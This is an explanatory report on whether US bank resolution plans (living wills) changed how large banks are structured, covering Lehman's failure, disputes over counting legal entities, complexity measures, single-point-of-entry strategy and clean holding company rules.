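# Whether resolution planning changed how large banks are structured and run, and what that suggests for AI contingency plans

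## What resolution plans are and what they were meant to change

A resolution plan, also called a living will, is a document in which a large bank explains how, if it failed, its managers and the authorities could wind it down or reorganise it without a public rescue or wide damage to the financial system. Congress created the requirement in section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main legislative response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the first banks filed in July 2012. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) receive and judge the plans. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, and the FDIC insures deposits and takes over insured banks that fail.

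The agencies wanted banks to change how they were structured and run, as well as write plans. In guidance for the eight largest American banks, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) wrote that each firm should show that it had assessed and acted on the obstacles its structure and business posed to an orderly failure. They also wrote that managers should consider resolvability, meaning how easily the group could fail in an orderly way, in everyday decisions about structure, capital and cash. Whether the banks did this or mainly learned to write plans is still disputed.

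### How a banking group is built, and how Lehman came apart

A large bank is usually a group of separately incorporated companies, or legal entities, though customers think of it as one company. The holding company at the top owns the others, issues the group's shares and much of its long-term debt, and has few customers of its own. Below it are an insured bank, which takes deposits and makes loans, and a broker-dealer, which trades securities and holds them for clients. Subsidiaries in London, Frankfurt or Tokyo do similar work under foreign law.

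These companies depend on one another. The FDIC noted in the Federal Register, when it revised one of its planning rules in 2024, that many insured banks have a broker-dealer subsidiary or affiliate that serves the bank's own customers. Several companies may also rely on the same computer systems, payment connections and staff, which one of them owns or employs for the rest.

A failing group can no longer operate as one business, because each kind of company has its own insolvency law. The holding company can file for bankruptcy, but an insured bank cannot, and the FDIC takes it over as receiver. *Living Wills* (Carpenter 2014), a legal guide for Congress, lists two other regimes, the Securities Investor Protection Act for broker-dealers and state law for insurance companies. A foreign subsidiary answers to the courts and regulators of its own country, which put local creditors first.

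The standard example of what can follow is Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank whose holding company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with very little preparation. The parent had managed the group's cash centrally, collecting it from subsidiaries and sending it back as they needed it, but those payments stopped when it filed. The London broker-dealer, which depended on this cash, entered British insolvency proceedings the same day, and some hedge funds that kept securities there waited years to recover them. The New York broker-dealer stayed open for a few more days on Federal Reserve loans, sold its core business to Barclays and then entered a separate liquidation.

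Matters were made worse by derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Lehman's parent had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' derivatives, and standard terms let the other side terminate if the guarantor went bankrupt. American bankruptcy law exempts such contracts from the freeze it places on most creditors, and a great many counterparties terminated. Meanwhile, the officials running the separate insolvencies found that the records, systems and staff they needed belonged to a different Lehman company, or now to Barclays.

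No plan could have made Lehman solvent, but much of the disorder in its collapse came from arrangements its managers could have changed beforehand: where the cash was held, which company had guaranteed what, and who owned the computers. Resolution planning assumes that changing such arrangements in advance can make a bank's failure less disorderly.

### What section 165(d) requires

Section 165(d) requires a large financial group to report periodically on how it could go through a "rapid and orderly resolution" after material financial distress or failure. The agencies' regulation defines this as a reorganisation or liquidation under the Bankruptcy Code, within a reasonable time, that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to American financial stability. The group must supply a strategic analysis, the actions it proposes to take, and a description of its organisation, including its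 material entities (the companies that matter most to its main businesses) and how they depend on one another.

The plan has to work in ordinary bankruptcy. As a fallback, Dodd-Frank's Orderly Liquidation Authority lets the Treasury Secretary put a failing financial company under the FDIC's control if bankruptcy would seriously damage financial stability. A good plan should make that power unnecessary, which is one reason a filer is not allowed to assume that the FDIC will step in.

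Coverage was wide at first. Bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets had to file, along with large foreign banks and a few other firms that regulators had singled out, such as the insurer AIG. Carpenter counted more than 130 filers by the end of 2014. Congress raised the threshold in 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) gives the number of filers as 79, in three groups:

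- Eight American global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, file every two years. They are Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo.
- Sixteen groups, eleven of them foreign G-SIBs, file detailed plans every three years.
- The other 55 file every three years too, but after a first full plan they need only report what has changed.

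A foreign bank's plan covers its American subsidiaries and operations and leaves out the rest of the group.

Each plan has a public section that summarises the strategy, which the agencies post on their websites. A confidential section holds the proprietary and supervisory material. Outsiders judging whether a bank has changed must therefore rely on the bank's own summary, the agencies' published letters and ordinary financial reports.

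The statutory test is whether a plan is "credible" and would allow an orderly resolution. Congress did not define "credible", which, as Carpenter points out, left the agencies broad discretion. They later settled on two grades of weakness. A shortcoming raises questions about whether a plan would work, and the bank generally has until its next plan to fix it. A deficiency could undermine the plan, and the bank normally has 90 days to fix it. If the bank fails to do so, the agencies may impose stricter requirements or restrict its operations. If the deficiency remains after two more years, they may order the bank to sell assets or businesses.

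The two agencies classify a finding as a deficiency, the more serious grade, only if both agree. If one finds a deficiency and the other a shortcoming, they publish it as a shortcoming. GAO found seven such cases, so the published grade sometimes understates how serious one agency thought the problem was.

### Holding-company plans and bank-level plans

The FDIC also requires some of the same groups to file separate plans for their insured banks. In this report, that filing is the "bank-level plan" and the section 165(d) filing is the "holding-company plan." A good deal of recent criticism concerns only the bank-level plan.

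| | Holding-company plan | Bank-level plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act | An FDIC rule, final in January 2012 |
| Scope | The whole group | The insured bank |
| Insolvency law | Ordinary bankruptcy for the parent | FDIC receivership |
| Who carries it out | The company's managers, under a bankruptcy judge | The FDIC |
| Main purpose | To protect financial stability | To prepare the FDIC to handle that particular bank |

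Holding-company and bank-level plans overlap in time as well as in substance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the insured banks of G-SIBs must file full plans every other year, alternating with their parent companies. When the agencies released the public parts of the 2025 holding-company plans, the FDIC also released twelve bank-level plans, according to Orrick's *Fed and FDIC release the public sections of 64 banks’ living wills* (2025).

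This distinction matters when interpreting criticism of the plans. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill's complaint about "lengthy narrative plans", reported in ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026), accompanied a proposal to cut back only the bank-level filings. Jonathan Gould sits on the FDIC's board and heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he criticised both kinds of plan on different grounds. He argued that Congress never clearly authorised bank-level plans, and that they require a bank to tell the FDIC how to do its job. He accepted that holding-company plans have a clear mandate and some logic, since a company's managers normally propose what should happen to it in bankruptcy.

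### From annual filing to every two or three years

The agencies issued their joint rule in November 2011 and at first called for a plan every year. The largest groups filed in July 2012, but the agencies soon departed from the yearly schedule. Gould recounts that they postponed the 2013 deadline to October, told the banks to skip 2014 and received the next plans in July 2015. In April 2016 they rejected five of the eight G-SIBs' plans and issued detailed guidance for the 2017 round. The 2019 guidance largely repeats the 2017 guidance.

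In November 2019 the agencies changed the rule and moved filers to two-year or three-year cycles (Federal Register, *Resolution Plans Required*, 2019). This changed little for the eight G-SIBs, which had filed every two years from 2013 to 2019, but the new rule also let them alternate between full plans and shorter "targeted" ones. In the latest round, eight American groups and 56 foreign ones had to file by 1 July 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of those plans (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). The G-SIBs' next full plans are due in 2027.

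### The changes that planning was supposed to bring

All eight G-SIBs now plan to handle failure the same way, using a strategy regulators call single point of entry. Only the top holding company goes bankrupt. Before it files, it passes capital and cash down to its material subsidiaries, which stay open while their managers sell them, shrink them or wind them down in an orderly way.

Suppose that a parent has issued $100 billion of long-term bonds and lent $60 billion of the proceeds to its broker-dealer, which then loses $25 billion on bad trades. The parent forgives $25 billion of the loan. This restores the broker-dealer's capital, so its clients can keep dealing with it. The parent is now $25 billion poorer and files for bankruptcy, where its shareholders bear the loss first, followed by its bondholders.

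The alternative is multiple point of entry, in which the parent files for bankruptcy, the FDIC takes over the bank, and the other companies enter whatever proceedings apply to them. GAO reports that most of the groups that file full plans every three years use this strategy. It resembles Lehman's failure, except that the firm prepares for it in advance.

Single point of entry works only if several things are true of the group before the crisis, and these are the changes that supporters of planning claim to have brought about:

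- Fewer and simpler legal entities, with clear lines of ownership, so that the group does not break up along boundaries that make no business sense.
- A "clean" holding company, with no short-term debt or derivatives owed to outsiders and with enough equity and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses. Its bankruptcy should then neither start a run nor drag down its subsidiaries.
- Liquidity, meaning cash and easily sold assets, already inside the subsidiaries that would need it, and a binding contract that makes the group send more before the parent files.
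- Businesses that the group could sell quickly, and shared services that would keep running while it did so.

Each item corresponds to part of Lehman's collapse. By 2014, the agencies had also recommended new terms that stop counterparties from terminating derivatives as soon as the parent files for bankruptcy, as Carpenter describes.

Some of these changes came from a separate Federal Reserve regulation of January 2017 rather than from the plans. It requires a clean holding company and loss-absorbing debt, and Federal Reserve officials told GAO that it had helped to reduce the capital problems in resolution. In their 2019 guidance, the agencies acknowledged that such measures "cannot guarantee" a simple or smooth resolution.

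### The view that the plans became compliance documents

Gould, who has drafted resolution plans for banks, gives the fullest recent statement of the opposing view in his account of the holding-company plans. He describes teams at the banks and the agencies working for months or years on text and appendices, and calls the result "an extensive compliance exercise" that no director or official would use in an emergency. As evidence, he cites the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, neither of which followed the bank's plan.

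Those cases are weaker evidence against the American holding-company plans than they first appear. Credit Suisse's main plan was Swiss. Gould himself cites Silicon Valley Bank as a failure of bank-level planning. Two other American banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, had no holding company, according to GAO. None of the eight American G-SIBs has failed since 2012, so none of their plans has yet been used. The failures do support the narrower point that officials may not follow the plan in a crisis. Gould said in a statement from the OCC (2026) that a G-SIB's failure would "almost certainly" depart from its plan.

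His complaint that the plans are useless is also in tension with his objection that the guidance behind them has had too much effect. He says the guidance led holding companies to "reshape and reform their organizations" and produced projections of the capital and liquidity needed in resolution that have acted as binding limits on the banks. If he is right, the process of planning changed the banks, even if the plans themselves are unreadable. The remaining dispute is over whether the agencies had the legal authority to bring about those changes this way and whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

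### Paper, capability and structural change

Since "the bank changed" can mean several things, it helps to grade the evidence by what exactly is different.

Paper change means a new document exists. Silicon Valley Bank is a clear example, because it had a bank-level plan, but Gould doubts that either the bank or the FDIC had planned for what happened when it failed in March 2023. On a Friday, the FDIC set up a temporary institution to pay out insured deposits. By Sunday, the government had invoked an emergency exception that let the FDIC go beyond the cheapest solution.

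Capability change means that the bank can do something it could not do before and has demonstrated it to someone. After reviewing the 2023 plans, the agencies criticised Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase for weaknesses related to derivatives. According to GAO, one ability the agencies look for in this area is modelling how the bank would unwind its portfolio, counterparty by counterparty. In May 2026 the agencies announced that all four banks had dealt with the weaknesses. This is better evidence than a document, because examiners had found a specific fault and later judged it fixed. However, supervisors made that judgement in calm conditions and based it largely on confidential material.

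The agencies' demands have moved in this direction. Officials told GAO that early reviews dealt with fundamentals and later ones with the substance of the strategy and the capabilities behind it. Since 2024 the agencies have also expected the G-SIBs to have an "assurance framework", a standing system for testing those capabilities and reporting on them. Gould sees this as another layer of requirements. It may equally be a response to his complaint, since a tested capability is more useful in an emergency than a long narrative.

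Structural change is a change to the organisation or its balance sheet, such as eliminating a subsidiary, moving a debt or holding cash in a different entity. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, placed an intermediate holding company between its parent and most of its non-bank subsidiaries. The intermediate company holds resources that it must pass to key subsidiaries if the parent nears bankruptcy. Outsiders can often confirm such changes from corporate filings, without relying on a supervisor's account. They cannot tell from the filings whether the money would arrive in time, which is a question of capability, or whether the bank would have reorganised anyway because of tax, capital rules or cost.

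## How to count a bank's legal entities and how far the number fell

Most of the largest American banks seem to have fewer companies in their groups than they had around 2010, but the size of the drop depends on which companies are counted. Published counts for 2013 differ by a factor of three for JPMorgan Chase and by a factor of forty for Goldman Sachs. A lower count is also weak evidence that a group would be easier to wind down.

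### Why the number matters in a failure

Carmassi and Herring observe that large banks mostly run themselves by line of business, with little regard for which company does what (*The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, 2016). Anyone trying to sell a failed bank's currency-trading business must first find out which companies hold its contracts, employ its traders and own its software. Once those companies enter separate insolvency proceedings, as Lehman's did, different officials hold the answers. Carmassi and Herring argue that this made it virtually impossible to preserve whatever value Lehman still had as a working business.

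Single point of entry weakens this argument somewhat. If only the parent goes bankrupt, its solvent subsidiaries need not enter bankruptcy proceedings, however many there are. But the parent's money still has to reach the right subsidiaries through any companies in between, and managers still have to sell or close businesses that may be spread across dozens of entities. If the strategy fails, the subsidiaries will probably enter separate proceedings, and the number of entities will then matter a great deal.

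A bank can also have too few companies. The law often requires a bank to put its securities or insurance business in a separate company, and separation can protect depositors from losses elsewhere in the group. Separation also brings tax benefits. Carmassi and Herring found that 28 G-SIBs had, on average, 2.6 times as many majority-owned subsidiaries as the 28 largest non-financial firms. They attributed most of the difference to regulation, because banks and non-financial firms face broadly similar taxes.

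### What the agencies ask of a bank

The agencies set no target number. They ask each bank to write its own rules for deciding which companies it should have and how those companies should relate to one another, and then to apply them. In the trade these are "legal entity rationalization" criteria. Flood, Kenett and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Bank Holding Companies*, set out what the guidance for the 2017 plans expected such criteria to achieve:

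- Clean lines of ownership, with few intermediate holding companies, and clear routes for money between the parent and its material operating entities.
- Protection of the insured bank from risks that arise in the group's non-bank companies.
- As little as possible of the complexity that could impede an orderly resolution, and few redundant or dormant companies.

The criteria also have to keep working as the bank changes its technology, its businesses or the countries where it operates. Only the part about redundant and dormant companies is directly about how many companies a bank has, so a bank with 2,000 companies could meet the other criteria while one with 200 fails them.

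Some banks struggled to write such criteria. In August 2014 the agencies told the largest filers to simplify their structures so that legal entities matched business lines. In April 2016, according to Flood and colleagues, the agencies still found too little progress at four of the eight American G-SIBs, and they judged the criteria of JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo inadequate. That December they found Wells Fargo's revised plan still inadequate and barred the bank from setting up new international units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank had corrected the plan.

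### How far the counts fell

The most widely used comparison is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020), which covers the 50 largest American bank holding companies in mid-2007 and the 50 largest in mid-2017. The median number of legal entities per company fell from 59.5 to 39, the mean from 232 to 189 and the maximum from 2,834 to 1,258.

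The same two researchers gave different figures in an earlier post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Have the Biggest U.S. Banks Become Less Complex?* (2018). In that post, the median fell from 84 to 42.5, a drop of about half rather than the roughly one-third reported in the article, and the maximum fell from over 2,800 to 1,335. Both draw on the banks' regulatory filings, but the article is later and fuller, so its figures are better to use.

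Even so, the median is a poor measure of the effect of resolution planning. Only 19 of the 50 groups in the 2017 list had at least $50 billion in assets, the threshold at which a bank holding company then had to file a plan. The two lists also contain different banks. By 2017, larger groups had acquired Wachovia and National City, for example, and smaller banks had taken their places.

The mean is more useful, because multiplying it by 50 gives the total. The groups had 11,584 companies in 2007 and 9,474 in 2017, a drop of 2,110. The two groups with the most companies had 4,734 between them in 2007. In 2017 no group had more than 1,258, so the top two had at most 2,516. That is at least 2,218 fewer than in 2007, which is more than the whole decline. The other 48 groups therefore had at least 108 more companies in total in 2017 than the other 48 had in 2007. The net simplification was all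 at the very top of the list, among the kind of banks the agencies had concentrated on.

Comparing only two dates can also miss changes in between. Carmassi and Herring followed 29 G-SIBs worldwide from 2002 to 2013, counting only subsidiaries in which the parent had majority control. The average number per bank rose from 500 in 2002 to 1,078 at the end of 2011, then slipped to 1,002 by the end of 2013. The change over those last two years varied widely by bank. Citigroup fell from 3,490 to 1,997 and Bank of America from 2,191 to 1,891, while JPMorgan Chase rose from 972 to 1,246.

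Mergers explain a good part of the rise. A bank that buys another usually leaves the acquired companies in place, because closing or combining them costs money and takes managers' time. The Federal Reserve's database shows JPMorgan with 1,569 subsidiaries at the end of 2003 and 3,406 a year later, after it had bought Bank One. The total jumped again in 2008, from 3,683 to 5,384, when JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns and the assets of Washington Mutual. By June 2013 the total had fallen to 4,059.

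Carmassi and Herring tested this statistically across the 29 banks. When they looked at size alone, 1% more assets went with about 0.9% more subsidiaries. Once they controlled for fixed differences between banks and for changes common to all banks in a given year, the effect of size was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of large mergers remained. They estimate that buying a bank with half as many subsidiaries as the buyer goes with roughly 20% more subsidiaries afterwards. Some of the later decline therefore probably came from banks slowly tidying up after crisis-era mergers, which they might have done anyway. Correa and Goldberg have since tried to estimate how much of the change resolution planning itself caused.

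The least favourable assessment of the early plans came from the Office of Financial Research, a research body within the US Treasury. Its brief *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?* (Bright, Glasserman and colleagues, 2016) compared two successive sets of public plans from the eight American G-SIBs, with data for the end of 2013 and the end of 2014. The number of critical operations had not changed at any bank, the number of core business lines had barely changed, and four banks listed exactly as many material entities as before. The brief concluded that the banks had not become less complex. But one year is a short time to reorganise a bank, and the comparison ends before the rejections of April 2016, so it shows only that the first few rounds of planning produced little visible simplification.

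### Why two counts of JPMorgan disagree

The same brief lists 3,119 legal entities at Goldman Sachs, 3,047 at Morgan Stanley and 2,543 at JPMorgan Chase in October 2015. These totals look impossible to reconcile with Goldberg and Meehl's maximum of 1,258 for any group twenty months later. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that the largest count had fallen by 60%.

Differences in which banks were sampled explain much of the conflict. Goldberg and Meehl leave out seven firms that became bank holding companies after 2008. Two of these, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, have the highest totals in the brief, so Goldberg and Meehl's maximum does not account for them.

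JPMorgan is harder to explain because it appears in both sets of figures. To fit under the 2017 maximum, it would have had to shed at least half its companies in twenty months. It may have shed some, but the counting rules also differ, and an appendix to Carmassi and Herring's article shows how much different rules can change the count.

The Federal Reserve publishes banks' corporate structures through its National Information Center (NIC). The main test for including a company is 25% control, but the NIC also lists companies that meet other reporting criteria and some whose relationship with the bank is "of interest" to the Federal Reserve. Bankscope, a commercial database, allows a stricter test, under which the parent must own at least 50.01% at every link in the chain of ownership. If a bank holds 30% of a property company, that company counts toward the bank's NIC total but not its Bankscope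 total. Goldman Sachs makes many such investments on its own account, and Carmassi and Herring suggest that they explain its very large NIC total.

| Count | Rule for including a company | JPMorgan Chase | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmassi and Herring, from NIC, 2013 | 25% control, plus others of interest to the Federal Reserve | 4,059 (June) | 14,814 (December) |
| Carmassi and Herring, from Bankscope, December 2013 | At least 50.01% at every link | 1,246 | 356 |
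| Bright and colleagues, from NIC, October 2015 | No threshold stated | 2,543 | 3,119 |
| Goldberg and Meehl, from Federal Reserve filings, mid-2017 | "Significant ownership positions or controlling interests" | 1,258 at most | Left out |

Neither of the last two works gives a percentage, so nobody can convert one figure into the other. The 2007 data allow a rough test. NIC listed 3,683 JPMorgan companies at the end of that year, while Goldberg and Meehl's highest mid-year figure for any bank was 2,834. Unless JPMorgan added hundreds of companies in six months, their rule already excluded at least a fifth of the companies NIC counted, five years before the first resolution plan. A difference in rules therefore probably explains part of the gap between 2,543 and 1,258. Closures may explain the rest, but we can't work out how much each contributed from the published figures.

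Even two figures from NIC may not be comparable. Carmassi and Herring used NIC data to report 14,814 companies for Goldman Sachs at the end of 2013. Bright and colleagues charted Goldman at the same date on a scale that stops at 4,000, so they had presumably filtered the data. Most of the difference between 14,814 and the 3,119 reported for October 2015 seems to come from the filter, so it doesn't show that Goldman closed four-fifths of its companies.

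The count also depends on which database is used. At the end of 2010, Bankscope listed 2,120 majority-owned subsidiaries for Wells Fargo, while Flood and colleagues counted 1,544 by including every company they found in NIC. The Bankscope count used the stricter ownership rule and so should not have been higher, which means the databases must also differ in which companies they cover. Carmassi and Herring report that specialists inside some of the banks consider Bankscope's data flawed, but they used it because no official source covers all G-SIBs consistently.

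Between 2008 and 2013, JPMorgan's entity count fell by a quarter in the NIC data but rose from 1,000 to 1,246 in Bankscope. The bank may have disposed of minority stakes while adding companies it fully controlled, but differences in the databases' coverage could produce the same pattern. A reported percentage cut in a bank's entities is of very little use unless readers know the database, ownership threshold and exclusions behind it, and these are the same for both dates.

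### Material entities

Counting only material entities avoids some of these problems. Banks must name these entities in the public section of the plan, so an outsider can compare one plan with the next without a database. The eight American G-SIBs named 170 in 2017 and 166 in 2019, according to *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*, an article from the financial news service Risk.net. Bright and colleagues' totals for 2015 add up to 13,682 companies across the same eight banks, so only about one company in eighty counts as material under the plans.

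The total fell only slightly, from 170 to 166. Four banks shortened their lists, and JPMorgan, which ended with 24 entities, cut the most. Each of the four cut at least one entity and JPMorgan cut more than the others, so together they cut at least five. At least one other bank must therefore have lengthened its list.

This count also has a weakness, because the bank decides which entities are material, within the agencies' definition and subject to their review. The list may be shorter because the bank merged two important companies, which is a structural change, or because it reclassified one of them, which is a change only on paper. A business may also have shrunk until it no longer qualifies. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look up what happened to each company that left the list.

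Material entities are nevertheless closer to what matters in a failure, because most of the other companies hold very few assets. Citigroup had 1,945 majority-owned subsidiaries in June 2014. Asset data were available for only 165 of them, and Carmassi and Herring identified 31 with assets above $10 billion. But a company with hardly any assets may run the payroll or hold the software licences for the whole group, so Carmassi and Herring want banks to classify companies that provide critical services as material whatever their size.

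### What a count leaves out

A bank under pressure to show fewer companies will sensibly start with dormant ones. Those with no staff, customers or licence are among the easiest to close, although an unfinished lawsuit can delay closure for years. Carmassi and Herring suspect that some companies exist only through carelessness, since in some places it can be easier to create a new company than to find a suitable existing one. They expected living wills to be effective at getting rid of such companies. Removing them is a real change and follows the guidance, but removing 500 shells may leave the difficult parts of a resolution unchanged.

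Data on the remaining companies' activities support this caution. Goldberg and Meehl sorted the companies into six broad types of business, such as banking, insurance and fund management. The average group was active in 5.1 of the six in 2007 and 4.9 in 2017. On a finer classification, the average fell from 13.6 industries to 11.5. Among the ten largest groups, the mix of businesses changed far more than the range. Portfolio management vehicles grew from 24% of financial subsidiaries to 43%, while non-bank lenders and other non-bank intermediaries fell from 36% to 12%. Many of the non-financial companies are vehicles for investing in community housing, which banks set up partly to earn tax credits. Companies like these probably wouldn't have made Lehman's collapse much worse.

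Location matters more, since foreign courts and regulators cause some of the worst difficulties. Across the 50 groups, the number of foreign companies fell from 2,262 to 1,963. That drop of about 300 was part of a net decline of 2,110 companies, so American companies made up roughly six-sevenths of the decline. The largest number of countries in which any one group had a company fell from 80 to 69. More encouragingly, the number of foreign banking entities, which are likely to have depositors and a local supervisor, fell from 100 to 69.

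Layers of ownership also remained. Bright and colleagues found that the average subsidiary of an American G-SIB sat four to six levels below the parent, and that some sat as many as twenty levels down. They also counted the links between material entities. JPMorgan's 2015 plan described 140 operational links, such as one company providing services to another, and 52 financial ones. Goldman Sachs described 82 and 30, and Wells Fargo only 7 and 8. These counts can't be used to rank the banks, because some reported their links much more fully than others. But they do show that two dozen material entities can have well over a hundred links between them, which closing dormant subsidiaries would not remove.

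### Measuring how the companies are arranged

Flood and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on how the companies are arranged as well as how many there are. They reason that officials can deal fairly easily with a block of similar companies under one regulator, but have more trouble when companies of different kinds are mixed together in the ownership structure.

The method treats the group as a network in which each company is a point and each ownership stake is a line. Every company gets a label, such as national bank or broker-dealer. The next step is to find the patches, meaning sets of companies with the same label that are connected without passing through a company of another kind. If there are M patches and N different labels, the basic score is

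complexity = M − N.

A group scores zero if each kind of company sits in a single patch. The paper's example has four kinds of company. When they are scattered about the group, they form eight patches and the group scores 4. When the same companies are sorted by kind, they form five patches, because two national banks still sit apart, and the group scores 1. Detaching all the companies in the miscellaneous category means cutting six ownership links in the scattered version and one in the sorted version.

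Real groups are messier, because two subsidiaries may jointly own a third, which creates a loop in the network. For them the score becomes

complexity = M − N + L,

where L is the number of independent loops in the ownership network, minus those that stay entirely within one kind of company.

Wachovia, which Wells Fargo bought at the end of 2008, became more complex by this measure even as its number of companies fell. Between late 2006 and the third quarter of 2008, it went from 1,388 companies to 1,037, a drop of a quarter that a supervisor looking only at the count would have taken as a sign the bank was getting simpler. Over the same period, patches rose from 249 to 298 and loops between different kinds of company rose from 222 to 394, while the number of labels stayed at 14. These changes raised its score by almost half, from 457 to 678.

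After the merger, the number of companies in Wells Fargo fell 10%, from 1,710 at the end of 2008 to 1,544 two years later, while its score fell less than 1%, from 1,062 to 1,054. Most of the companies it removed seem to have been easy to detach.

The score also depends on how the companies are labelled. When Flood and colleagues labelled Wachovia's companies by location instead of type, the bank's score fell from 955 to 684. They don't claim to have shown that a high score means a slower or costlier resolution, which would require comparing scores with actual failures. Their before-and-after figures for Wachovia and Wells Fargo all predate the first resolution plans, so they help show how to measure complexity but aren't evidence of what planning achieved.

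A more practical obstacle is that many of the labels are uninformative. In October 2015 NIC classed 1,776 of JPMorgan's 2,543 companies as "Domestic Entity Other", a catch-all that doesn't show what a company does. A measure of how different kinds of company are mixed together cannot be very informative when 70% of them share that label. Supervisors could calculate it with better labels, since the confidential sections of the plans match companies to business lines in far more detail.

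## How to tell whether the holding company can fail on its own

Under single point of entry, a group with hundreds of subsidiaries can still fail in an orderly way if the company at the top can go bankrupt while the rest stay open. The parent must absorb its subsidiaries' losses and send them its money before it files, without anyone outside the group being able to stop it. An outsider can check some of this in published accounts, especially what the parent owes and to whom. It is harder to judge whether the money would arrive in time, because none of the eight American G-SIBs has had to send it.

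### From a subsidiary's loss to the parent's bankruptcy

Suppose a parent has $120 billion in assets. It owns shares in its subsidiaries worth $70 billion, has lent them $40 billion and holds $10 billion in cash. Shareholders provided $70 billion of the funding and bondholders provided $50 billion, and none of the bonds is due soon. The subsidiaries then lose $90 billion on bad trades.

They had equity of 70, so they now owe 20 more than they own. Without help, they would have to enter insolvency proceedings, and many of their clients and lenders would leave first.

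The parent's board has to decide when to act. The Federal Reserve and FDIC expect each bank to set triggers beforehand, based on capital, liquidity and market conditions. Each trigger should lead to a specific action, such as informing the board, supporting the subsidiaries or filing for bankruptcy. The final triggers have to come while the parent still has money to send to its subsidiaries and its lawyers have time to prepare the bankruptcy petition. But a trigger that comes too early could push a bank into a bankruptcy it might have avoided. When a commenter raised this, the agencies replied that in a real crisis a bank could recalculate its needs from actual conditions. This works only if the bank can rerun its models within days.

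Once the board decides to go ahead, the parent forgives the 40 of loans and passes down its 10 of cash. The subsidiaries' equity becomes

−20 + 40 + 10 = 30.

The subsidiaries are solvent again. The parent's only remaining asset is its shares in them, now worth 30, and it owes its bondholders 50, so it files for bankruptcy. Shareholders lose all of their 70 and bondholders lose 20. Together they bear the whole loss of 90, and the subsidiaries' depositors, clients and trading partners lose nothing.

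The subsidiaries then keep operating, but for how long varies by bank. JPMorgan Chase (2025) plans for a smaller group to survive under a new holding company. It could pay the old parent's creditors by selling shares in the new company to the public, giving them the shares, or selling more businesses. Under Goldman Sachs' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025), the firm would sell a few businesses and wind down nearly everything else, and it has forecast its capital and cash over 18 months of this process.

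The example also shows how large a loss the structure can absorb. In theory the limit is 120, the sum of the subsidiaries' equity, the loans and the cash. In practice it is lower, because nobody will trade with a company that has no equity. The agencies expect regulated subsidiaries to be "well-capitalized" afterwards, and others to have about as much capital as an investment-grade credit rating usually requires. If that means equity of 30 in the example, the largest loss the group can handle this way is 90. After a loss of 100, the subsidiaries would still be solvent, with equity of 20, but their clients might leave anyway.

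### How overnight borrowing breaks the sequence

Now suppose that 20 of the parent's 50 of debt is overnight funding, which lenders must agree to renew every day, and only 30 is long-term bonds. When news of the loss gets out, the overnight lenders refuse to renew. The parent uses its 10 of cash to repay half of what it owes them. It can then file for bankruptcy with no cash left, or demand 10 back from its subsidiaries to repay the other half.

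| | All 50 long-term | 20 overnight, parent files when its cash is gone | 20 overnight, parent calls in 10 of its loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash passed to the subsidiaries | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Subsidiaries' equity after the parent forgives its remaining loans | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Overnight lenders' loss | None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Bondholders' loss | 20 of 50 | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The parent's creditors lose 20 in total in each case, but the subsidiaries do much worse if there is a run. In the last column, they hand over 10 of cash instead of receiving 10, just when their own clients are withdrawing money. Lenders have a reason to run because, in the middle column, the half who leave first get everything back and the half who wait recover 50 cents on the dollar. An actual run would probably also increase the original loss of 90, since a bank that sells assets in a hurry gets poor prices.

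The same reasoning appears in the Federal Reserve's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* (2017), known as the TLAC rule. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to let parent companies keep borrowing short-term against collateral, arguing that these loans were a useful source of cash. The Federal Reserve refused. If the parent filed for bankruptcy, the lender could not sell the collateral immediately, and the collateral might lose value in the meantime. A lender who knew this might well withdraw its money early too. Many short-term lenders are money market funds and similar firms that are themselves vulnerable to runs, so their losses could spread.

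### What a clean holding company may not owe

The TLAC rule turns the idea of a clean holding company into a list. For the parents of the eight G-SIBs, it bans or limits these liabilities:

- **Short-term debt to outsiders.** The parent may not issue debt with an original maturity of less than a year, and it may not take deposits.
- **Derivatives and similar contracts with outsiders.** The ban extends to repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans in the form of a sale and buy-back. The Federal Reserve turned down requests to exempt hedges and trades that go through a clearing house. It pointed out that a clearing house may also sell a failed member's collateral immediately.
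- **Guarantees that let a subsidiary's counterparty terminate when the parent fails.** Lehman's parent had given many such guarantees. The ban applies only to new agreements and exempts contracts for which another banking rule already restricts termination.
- **Debts of the parent that a subsidiary guarantees, or that a creditor can offset against what it owes a subsidiary.** Either arrangement would send the parent's losses back down. The Federal Reserve thought that few parents had guarantees of this kind, so this part of the rule mainly prevents new ones.
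- **Other liabilities above a cap.** Unpaid bills, wages, taxes and some complex debt may not exceed 5% of the parent's loss-absorbing equity and long-term debt. The cap falls away if all the long-term debt ranks behind the parent's other debts.

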